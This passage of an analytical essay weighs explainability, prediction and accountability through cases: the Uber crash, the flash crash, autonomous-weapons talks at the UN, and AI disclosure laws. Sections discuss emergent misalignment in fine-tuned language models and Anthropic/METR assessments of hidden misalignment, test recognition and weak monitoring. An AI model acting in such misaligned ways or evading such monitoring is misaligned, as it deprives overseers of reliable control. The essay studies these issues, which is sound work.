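The case also shows how useful an explanation can be when somebody acts on it. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay, put a second operator back in the car, and moved its own radar to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing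 at no more than 25 miles per hour instead of 45. The simulation shows that engineers can repair a fault they understand, but not whether they would find the next one before somebody gets hurt.

### The flash crash

In Tempe, one company controlled the software, the car and the operator, whereas during the flash crash programs belonging to many firms were reacting to one another and no single firm was in charge. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, released their joint findings on 30 September, nearly five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The CFTC notes elsewhere that trading programs of this kind often run without human intervention.

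Kirilenko and colleagues studied records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They focused mainly on high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in large volumes without building up large holdings. They compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in the price, and found that the relationship was not significantly different while the price was collapsing. Slower short-term traders, whom the researchers call market makers, did behave differently during the crash.

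A forecaster who had watched the high-frequency traders from Monday to Wednesday would therefore have been roughly right about how they would trade on Thursday, but could still have been badly wrong about the market. The difference that day was that the mutual fund company was trying to sell 75,000 contracts, while the two groups of short-term traders together never held more than about 6,000. Just before the pause, buyers were waiting for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

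This gives limited support to the premise that harm can depend on other systems. The study describes the statistical behaviour of a group and didn't examine the programs themselves, so some may have been complicated or may have changed in ways the averages don't show. It also doesn't claim to establish causation.

A defender of prediction can reply that economists had foreseen this kind of crash. Two years earlier, Huang and Wang had published a model in which a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms the traders who normally absorb them, causing a crash without any bad news about the companies. The exchange had evidently expected something similar, since it had written a rule that paused trading to stop a run of automatic orders. Neither the economists nor the exchange could predict when a crash would come, but the exchange could write the rule without knowing the date. This is probably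 the best example of an aggregate forecast being useful despite an open future, and it worked because the exchange had built a response into the market.

It failed where no comparable response took effect. Speaking for CME Group, the exchange's owner, Duffy (2010) told a Senate committee that its markets had "functioned properly" that day, and discussed the need for consistent rules across markets. The company had an interest in saying so, but the claim is compatible with what happened, because one market can follow its rules and recover while the damage continues in others. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

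Explaining the crash didn't prevent another one in October 2014, in the market for US government bonds. That is a different market, and the explanation may have prevented other crashes we don't know about. But Kirilenko and colleagues think sudden crashes may be a normal feature of automated markets.

### Emergent misalignment

People knew before the flash crash that markets could collapse, but researchers working on language models found a kind of failure they hadn't been looking for. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. This is now called emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means that the model's behaviour departs from what its makers want.

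*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download, on risky financial data. The share of its answers that counted as misaligned rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

This is the clearest of the three cases of what van de Poel calls ignorance. Before anyone knew of the effect, a careful developer could have documented the training data, described the training method and measured how well the model performed its new task. None of this would have given the developer much reason to check how the model answered questions about other things. Explanations and forecasts would also have left out those answers.

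Once researchers knew what to look for, they made progress on both explaining and predicting the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal signals before and after the narrow training. The training had shifted the signals for unrelated questions in much the same way as those for the training examples, which partly explains why the bad behaviour spreads. The researchers could also use the signals from before the training to predict how well the model's answers to particular questions would score afterwards. So it does seem possible to explain and forecast the effect, and a developer who can do both can now check for it before releasing a model.

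Controlling the effect is harder. The researchers who trained Llama on financial data tried to correct it by adding a pattern associated with honesty to its internal signals as it worked. This raised its honesty score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method, higher than before the harmful training. But between 20.8% and 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by changing the pace of the training, but they didn't find a version that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved substantially better on other subjects.

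Their forecasts also concern questions that researchers had already chosen for detecting this problem. Such forecasts can help a developer worried about emergent misalignment, but they offer little protection against the next side effect of training that nobody has thought to test for.

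## What happens when the rules for autonomous weapons demand both?

An autonomous weapon may kill a civilian through a side effect that nobody thought to test for. Weapons are also the field where governments have come closest to requiring both explainability and predictability for lawful use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps victims of war and promotes the law that protects them, proposed this in May 2021. It recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", whether because of their design or how people use them. Versions of this requirement reached a United Nations draft, but governments removed them in September 2026.

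### Why the law of war needs forecasts

An officer who launches an autonomous weapon chooses an area, a period and a description of the targets, such as "tanks", instead of choosing a target and a moment as they would with artillery. The weapon then finds and attacks something that fits the description, so the officer doesn't know exactly what it will hit, where or when.

This creates a legal problem because, under the law of war, whether an attack is lawful depends largely on what the attacker expected. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons whose effects the attacker can't limit as the treaty requires. An officer who has no idea what a weapon will hit can't weigh the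 expected harm against the advantage. The United States, Israel and India are not parties to the treaty, but these rules bind them as customary law.

### One weapon in three settings

In his study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel separates three things people mean when they call a weapon predictable. Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance matches its performance in tests or earlier use. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate its individual actions, and predictability of effects is how well they can anticipate the consequences of using it. A drone that maps tunnels, for example, may work flawlessly every time, but nobody can predict where it will turn without knowing what is in the tunnels.

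A drone might circle over an area until its software recognises a tank, then dive into the tank and explode. The table shows how predictable such a drone would be in different settings.

| Setting | Technical predictability | Operational predictability | Predictability of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty tanks in an empty desert, in the same weather as the tests | High | Low: nobody knows which tank it will hit, or when | High: it will destroy a tank, with no civilians nearby |
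| Farmland after heavy snow, which the tests did not include | Low | Low | Low: it may miss the tanks or hit a snow-covered tractor |
| One tank in a busy town square, in the same weather as the tests | High | High: it will hit that tank | Low: the harm depends on who is walking past |

The ICRC's rule concerns the last column. Using the drone in the desert may comply with the rule even though nobody can foresee the drone's movements. In the town, its use may violate the rule even if the drone works exactly as it did in the tests. Engineers can improve a weapon's technical predictability, but the predictability of its effects also depends on where a commander uses it.

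An attack with predictable effects can still be unlawful. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, about two years earlier. A Ukrainian drone maker said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The drone maker was confident of the result, but such an attack is lawful only if the attacker has good reason to think that the people in the area are legitimate targets, or that any harm to civilians won't be excessive.

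The ICRC has never relied on prediction alone. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that armies use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries soldiers may no longer be carrying them when the weapon strikes. This restriction makes a weapon's effects easier to predict without requiring anyone to understand its software.

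The working paper also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a serious risk of unlawful killing, because wounded and surrendering soldiers are protected. A soldier who is a lawful target when the weapon takes off may surrender a minute later, and no test could reveal that in advance.

### Known unknowns

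Holland Michel's later report for UNIDIR, *Known Unknowns* (2021), examines failures of autonomous weapons that are certain to happen, although nobody can know beforehand when or how they will happen or whom they will hurt. They happen because dust and smoke obscure sensors, enemies disguise themselves, and battles produce situations that were absent from the training data.

Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target in one attack out of 100, and the mistakes are independent. An army that makes 200 attacks with it should expect about two mistakes, and the chance of at least one is about 87%. But the army can't use these figures to predict which attack will go wrong, or whether the weapon will hit a rock or a school bus.

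The law allows artillery even though some shells miss. Most stray shells land fairly near the point the gunners aimed at, so the gunners can keep that point a safe distance from the nearest houses. But an autonomous weapon that mistakes a tractor for a tank may strike anywhere in the area it is searching. A commander can limit the possible harm by making the area smaller or the search shorter, even if the error rate stays the same.

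The ICRC's word "sufficiently" allows some failures, as any workable rule must. It doesn't specify whether one wrong target in 100 is acceptable, and the answer presumably differs between a desert and a town.

### Do soldiers need explanations?

Article 36 is a British organisation that works on weapons law and is named after the provision of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review new weapons. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues for a legal requirement that people be able to understand and explain how autonomous weapons function. Such a rule would prohibit some kinds of system outright. It would also give officials something to examine during a weapon's development and help courts judge how people used the weapons that remained legal.

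This goes further than the ICRC, which asks for an explanation of a weapon's effects. An officer could explain an effect by saying that the drone hit a tractor because the tractor was hot and about the size of a tank. Explaining how the software functions would mean showing that it actually relied on heat and size.

한겨레21's *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, gives an example that supports Article 36. Software trained to recognise fighters with rifles might learn to look for people holding anything long and thin, and so also pick out civilians with umbrellas or crutches. Testers who never thought of umbrellas would miss this, but a faithful explanation that mentioned the long object might make an engineer think of them. Robbins's objection to demanding explanations of every harmless decision is weak here because killing somebody plainly requires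 a reason.

The philosopher Nathan Wood is more doubtful. In a 2024 article on explainable AI in the military, Wood points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI at all and that most military AI is simple enough to explain easily. For the systems that are opaque, Wood thinks explanations mainly help the people who design and repair them. Soldiers gain more from learning to work with a system than from an explanation of it, which may mislead them into thinking the system makes fewer mistakes than it does.

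The apartment-price experiments give some support to that last worry, because people who could see how a model worked were sometimes worse at correcting its errors. Even when a weapon has no AI, a commander may learn little from an explanation of how it works. The Israeli Harpy drone searches for radar signals and attacks their source. A commander can easily understand this and still not know whether the enemy has parked a radar beside a hospital.

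Wood's argument is weaker as an objection to a legal requirement, because the law also applies to the people who develop and approve weapons. If explanations help engineers find the umbrella fault, soldiers and civilians benefit even if no soldier reads one. Wood and Article 36 also disagree less than they first appear to, because Wood objects only to expecting too much of explainable AI in the military, and the two mostly have different readers in mind.

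Wood (2026) stresses the practical judgment of people who use opaque systems. Someone who has trained with a weapon for months may know that it performs badly in snow without being able to say why. This seems right, but people acquire such judgment by seeing their mistakes. An officer who launches a drone at a target 50 kilometres away may never find out what it hit, and a software update can make experience with the earlier version misleading.

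Others doubt that better knowledge of the weapon is enough. Many governments and the ICRC want people to keep meaningful control over the use of force, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A practical advantage of a ban is that nobody has to decide how much predictability is enough. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued against a ban, saying that robots might one day obey the law of war more reliably than soldiers, who get frightened, tired and angry. He may be right, but to show this for a particular robot, its makers would need to predict how it would behave in combat.

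### How the words left the UN draft

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts drew up possible elements of an agreement. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a text.

Two provisions in the draft resembled the ICRC's 2021 proposal. One prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The other required weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The table shows what happened to both provisions.

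| Version | Effects anticipated and limited | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Included | Absent |
| June and July 2026 | Included | Included |
| Final report, 4 September 2026 | Absent | Absent |

The first version is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in an online meeting in January complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The chair's June draft included it. In August the ICRC called both provisions essential and urged states to keep them.

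The final session began on 31 August. 한겨레21 reports that Russia, India and Israel objected to terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" because their meaning was unclear. The complaint had some basis, since UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), a press release about Holland Michel's study, had already described "significant ambiguity" about what it means for these systems to be predictable and understandable.

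The next day, a representative of the University of Nottingham defined traceability as recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. The representative defined predictability as reliably anticipating the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use, and explainability as understanding them in those conditions.

These definitions would have addressed much of the complaint, but they are less demanding than they sound. Someone might understand what a weapon does without knowing why. Predictability and explainability also apply only in foreseeable conditions, so a weapon could meet both standards and still kill somebody in a situation nobody had foreseen.

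Turkey argued that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, but that the systems still had to be predictable. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended attacks, because people who understand how a system reaches its results can look for biases and correct them.

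Israel wanted the clause on anticipating and limiting a weapon's effects to mention only limiting them. It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort before an attack to estimate the harm using the information available, but doesn't make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of using it. The United States said the clause repeated another one, under which states may use autonomous weapons only in accordance with international law. Austria answered that the clause had been in the draft for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing law.

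Israel and the United States can't both have been right, because the clause either restated an existing duty for attackers to anticipate effects or added a new one. Israel has a point about the wording, since the treaty's definition of an indiscriminate attack mentions limiting effects but not anticipating them. But it is hard to see how an officer could reasonably estimate the harm from a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate. The clause also required only as much foresight as the law does.

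The final report contains neither provision and none of the four words about predictability and explainability. States also dropped a limit on how many attacks a weapon may make by itself, and a rule against significant changes to its targets or mission without human approval. Human Rights Watch still considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

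Those negotiations did not begin. The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 after a night of bargaining. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal from about 2 a.m. to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

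The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The missing words could be restored during those two years, but the states that opposed them in September can block them again. The ordinary law of war still applies to these weapons.

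### Who decides what is sufficient?

Even if the ICRC's rule became law, somebody would have to decide whether a weapon's effects were predictable enough. The December 2025 draft left most of that work to the states that develop and use the weapons. It said they should test the weapons, including in realistic simulations, and review whether their use would be legal. It encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. If an incident might have broken the law, the state was to investigate it through its own internal procedures. The draft named no outside inspector and set no acceptable error rate.

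Before each attack, a commander would also have to judge whether the weapon suited that place and time. Courts have a rough test for such judgments. In its 2003 verdict on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The test resembles foreseeability in civil law and depends on what the attacker could have known. If nobody tested the drone in snow, a commander may argue that its mistake was unforeseeable, while a prosecutor may say that launching an untested weapon was itself unreasonable.

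A state could test a weapon more exactly by describing the conditions in which it intends to use it, then measuring how often it picks the wrong target in them. If the weapon makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, the testers can be 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions is below about 1%. The state could publish the error rate it considers acceptable for each kind of place, with a stricter limit for towns than for deserts. Reviewers could also study what the software responds to, in case it has learned to look for the wrong things, such as umbrellas.

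But an enemy will try to create conditions that the testers left out. The weapon itself may also be hard to define. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, the legal scholar Aurel Sari discusses the final report's description of an autonomous weapon as a "combination" of weapons and technological components "operating together". In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may check it, and whichever weapon is available may attack. Sari points out that the combination can change with the circumstances and that people can't always determine it in advance. Testers can't run 300 trials of a combination that first forms during a battle.

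A government also has reasons to judge leniently a weapon it has already paid for, especially if its enemies have something similar. If it concluded that the weapon was sufficiently predictable, the December draft would not have required it to show anyone else the test results.

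## Does disclosure make anyone answerable?

Suppose a government had to publish its test results for an autonomous weapon, and they showed that it picked the wrong target in one attack out of 20. Journalists could report this and other governments could protest, but the army could go on using the weapon. The army would be answerable only if it had to give its reasons to a body entitled to demand them, and fully accountable only if that body could act if those reasons were inadequate. Disclosure provides facts that such a body could use to question the army, but it doesn't create the body or give it any power.

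### Reasons that somebody can demand

O'Shaughnessy (2023) points out in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* that when only a system's developers use its explanations, their engineers write them, decide whether they are good enough and choose what to do next. This may still improve the product, but outsiders can't force a change. Uber was close to this position before the Tempe crash, and federal investigators listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated driving tests among the contributing factors.

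Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that answerability makes demands for transparency and explainability enforceable. A rule that systems must be explainable has little effect if nobody can call a company to account for breaking it. They recommend asking who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, for what purpose and by what mechanism. The answers determine how much explanation is enough. A lender may owe a refused applicant the main reasons for one decision, while a regulator looking for discrimination needs the records of thousands of decisions and may not care about any single one.

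They also distinguish information that an operator has to provide unasked ("push") from information that people seek to understand or challenge something ("pull"). Most transparency in ethical guidelines is push. For example, a bank may publish a description of how it scores its customers, but this may not help a customer whose file contains somebody else's debts.

American credit law has combined the two for half a century. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex or marital status, and the rules under it entitle anyone refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. As O'Shaughnessy explains, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered and include every principal one. The regulators think giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. They allow lenders, for example, to name the factors on which the applicant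 scored furthest below the average applicant, such as length of employment.

In 2022 the US consumer finance regulator added that a lender can't excuse a missing explanation by saying its technology is too complicated to understand. It also warned that explanations based on a simplified stand-in for the real model might not be accurate enough. The regulator had been more accommodating under the previous administration, so how strict the rule is depends partly on who is in office. Still, O'Shaughnessy reports that the duty to explain already makes lenders cautious about opaque models and may lead them to prefer readable ones. An officer at one lender said it forces developers to ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world what they rely on.

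This is probably the best evidence that answerability can prevent harm, because the prospect of having to give reasons affects the design before anybody is refused. It isn't conclusive. Some analysts find that the notices are rarely clear or useful to the people who receive them, and a lender may avoid variables it would be embarrassed to cite and still be no fairer.

### Why seeing a system may change nothing

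The best-known critique of transparency as a form of accountability is *Seeing without knowing* (2018), by the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford. It lists ten limits of the ideal, which fall into four groups according to what goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | Limits |
|---|---|
| People see the problem but can't change it | The organisation can withstand exposure. Individuals have to find, interpret and act on the information by themselves. |
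| Disclosure does harm or hides things | It can expose vulnerable people. An organisation can bury the important facts in trivial ones. Professionals can stage openness while protecting their expertise. The debate can shrink to a choice between total secrecy and total openness. |
| People see the system but don't understand it | Looking at the parts may not reveal how the whole behaves. Even the builders may be unable to explain it. The system may change after the inspection. |
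| Openness doesn't bring trust | People trust for different reasons, and designers may distrust whoever is looking. |

The first group is the most serious, because better information wouldn't help. Ananny and Crawford's example is data brokers, companies that buy and resell personal information. Reporters and scholars have repeatedly exposed the trade, but it has so far withstood calls for transparency. Once a fact about someone enters the market, its source is often impossible to trace. Most of the people in the files aren't the brokers' customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

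An organisation that has to hand over its records can bury the incriminating page in hundreds of reams of printed paper. This tactic may have become less effective since 2018, because a language model can search a large archive quickly. But the model can miss things, and the organisation may be able to make the records hard to search.

In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, the social scientist danah boyd (2016) gives an example in which nobody was hiding anything. OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts web traffic, and its code is public. A serious flaw, later named Heartbleed, entered the code in 2011 and stayed there until 2014, even though hundreds of thousands of web servers depended on the program, thousands of excellent computer scientists worked with it, and everybody agreed on what it should do.

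Heartbleed shows that publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will inspect it. Publication was still of some use, since one of the people who eventually found the flaw was a Google engineer reading the public code. The flaw might have gone unnoticed for longer if the code had been secret. AI models now find software flaws too, so somebody is more likely to inspect public code, though that may be an attacker.

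Ananny and Crawford's alternative is to look across a system as well as inside it. They regard an algorithmic system as an arrangement of code, data, people, habits and institutions, and want to hold the whole arrangement accountable. In boyd's example, scheduling software designed to spread a shop's labour as efficiently as possible may give staff erratic hours and double shifts without sleep. The code does exactly what the programmers wanted, so to find the problem an investigator has to ask who chose efficiency as the goal, who can change it and whether the staff have any say.

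The Tempe investigators did much the same when they examined Uber's staffing of its cars and supervision of its operators as well as the software. But they still needed the software's records to know that the braking delay mattered, so looking across a system can supplement looking inside it but can't replace it.

It also carries a risk that Ananny and Crawford don't fully address. The more people and institutions an investigator includes, the easier it is for each of them to blame another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in the 1990s that responsibility for computer systems gets lost because so many people build and run them. An account of the whole arrangement therefore has to identify who could have changed what, or it will explain the harm without making anyone answerable.

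von Eschenbach, who thinks people should make the setting of an AI system worthy of trust and not just the machine, offers a way to think about the public's position. Airline passengers can't inspect an aircraft's software. They reasonably rely on it because regulators certify aircraft, airlines train pilots and independent investigators examine crashes. An opaque AI system in a setting like that might deserve more trust than a readable one whose owner answers to nobody. But people need some way to find out whether the institutions do their job. If an inspector never publishes anything, the public has replaced one black box with another.

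### Who should see what?

Defenders of transparency can accept most of this, because courts and regulators still need evidence. The useful question is then who should receive which information.

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017), the philosopher Paul de Laat starts from the position that everyone should see everything about a system, then tests it against four objections. Published data can violate people's privacy. People who know how a system works can game it. Competitors can copy it. The public may learn little because the disclosed model is too hard to understand.

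None of these objections applies to a site that ranks restaurants by averaging diners' ratings. The ratings are meant to be public, the formula is simple, and visitors are more likely to trust a ranking they can check. If restaurant owners learn that cleanliness counts, they will probably clean more. But a program that predicts tax fraud uses signs that merely correlate with fraud, so a fraudster who learns the signs can avoid them and keep cheating.

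De Laat concludes that, at least for the time being, only oversight bodies should get full transparency about such programs. They should see the data, the model and how the organisation uses it, because a bias in the data may show up only in the decisions. He also prefers models that people can understand, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

The gaming objection doesn't support secrecy for every prediction, though. If a lender discloses that it counts debt against applicants, and an applicant responds by paying off a loan, the applicant really has become a safer borrower. Secrecy is easier to justify when people can change an indicator without changing what it is supposed to predict.

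Inspectors can also be wrong, which is a more basic difficulty. An inspector checking a lift's brakes can apply established methods in private and report whether the lift passed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. If only a company and its evaluators see the evidence, other researchers can't criticise their judgment, and the field will struggle to develop standards. De Laat's solution therefore seems better suited to credit scoring than to the newest AI models, where outsiders may still disagree about what would count as a pass.

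A standard from the engineering body IEEE grades transparency by level, so a system need not be either totally open or secret. Winfield and colleagues describe a draft of the standard, which IEEE approved in its final form in December 2021. The draft has a separate scale for each of its five audiences, running from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that anyone could achieve). Level 1 describes what a well-designed system of the time would already offer, and some higher levels require techniques that researchers were still developing. A system either meets a level or doesn't, so an assessor can check it, and a buyer can specify the levels before anyone builds the system.

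For safety certifiers, the lowest level requires documents showing how the maker tested the system. Higher levels may require the source code and everything needed to repeat the tests, including where the training data came from. For bystanders, the lowest level requires only that a machine identify itself and be hard to mistake for anything else. A care robot could therefore score 4 for investigators and 1 for visitors who meet it in a corridor.

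The standard gives investigators and lawyers much of what they would need to hold a company to account. But its levels measure only what people can find out, so a robot could score 5 on all five scales in a country where nobody has the authority to switch it off.

### Disclosure laws in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is a test of how much legally required disclosure can achieve. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, presented it in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) as the country's first disclosure requirement for the largest AI companies. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

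The main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new model. They can black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information is missing and why. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

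The law thus makes companies answerable to the state in two ways: it bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company under the full duties. The penalties are for breaking the law's own rules, including the rule that a company must follow its published plan, so a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it may face no penalty.

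Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after industry lobbying, dropping provisions on safety and liability. They also narrowed its whistleblower protection, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the same evidence must rely on more general laws. This matters because regulators often learn that a disclosure is false only when an insider tells them.

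*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends the law as a first step that gathers evidence, since acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. Singer and his co-authors also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The law's definition of an incident supports their worry. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might fall outside both. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

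The European Union's AI Act gives the authorities more power to obtain information. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data, give technical information to businesses that build on the models, and keep fuller documentation for the authorities. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The public gets a summary while officials can ask for the details, which is close to what de Laat recommends.

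The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate such a model itself, require the company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Article 50 was originally due to apply from the same date. It generally requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI system and when an image or recording is a deepfake. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

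Article 50 requires disclosure in its simplest form. A caller who learns that the voice on the line is a machine's can hang up or ask for a person. But the caller can't tell from the notice whether the machine's advice is wrong, and the notice doesn't oblige the company to provide a person.

### What an outside reader found at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assesses the risks from the company's models. It breaks the argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings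 from "very low" to "low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read Anthropic's internal version of the report, including examples the company had withheld from the public. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low. But their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough, not that the safeguards or the training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

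De Laat's defenders can cite this, because a reader with more access judged the monitoring less favourably than the public could have. It also shows the value of a detailed argument. When a report numbers its claims, a reviewer can accept the conclusion while rejecting some of the support for it, which is impossible if the company says only that its models are safe. Which support the reviewer accepts matters for prevention, because a limit on capability is a poor long-term safeguard when each new model is more capable.

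The review was weaker as a form of accountability because Anthropic could veto publication or redact any criticism. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that its feedback changed no conclusions. They also call the review relatively lightweight, since they relied on the report alone.

Anthropic changed the terms that month, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it couldn't publish all of its safety information because some would help malicious people or competitors. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six evaluators moved into Anthropic and that the company can't veto what they publish. It can still require the removal of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*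 (2026).

Anthropic soon used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore knew what kind of evidence was missing, but they couldn't judge whether it supported the conclusions. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside researchers might have preferred a different one, which is the situation Cotra worries about.

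Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its social ties to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors for findings it dislikes.

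Gyges is right about the power to impose consequences, since METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't order it to delay a model. Embarrassment still matters to a company that wants to be seen as careful, and a published review can give an official with legal powers a reason to investigate. For example, California's attorney general might do so if METR found that a company's public claims about catastrophic risk were misleading.

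In the August report, Anthropic also admitted to a failure of the filters meant to block requests for help with making biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 until April 2026. Having to write regular reports may encourage a company to look for such failures, and publishing the reports lets others ask why nobody noticed sooner. But the public learned about this failure four months after it had ended.

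### Challenging a result without understanding it

People sometimes have a good reason to object to a decision even when nobody can explain it. The philosopher Joel Walmsley builds on this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (2020). He distinguishes openness about a system's developers and uses, which is fairly easy to achieve, from openness about its inner workings, which often isn't. Where the inner workings stay opaque, he tentatively suggests making sure people can contest the results.

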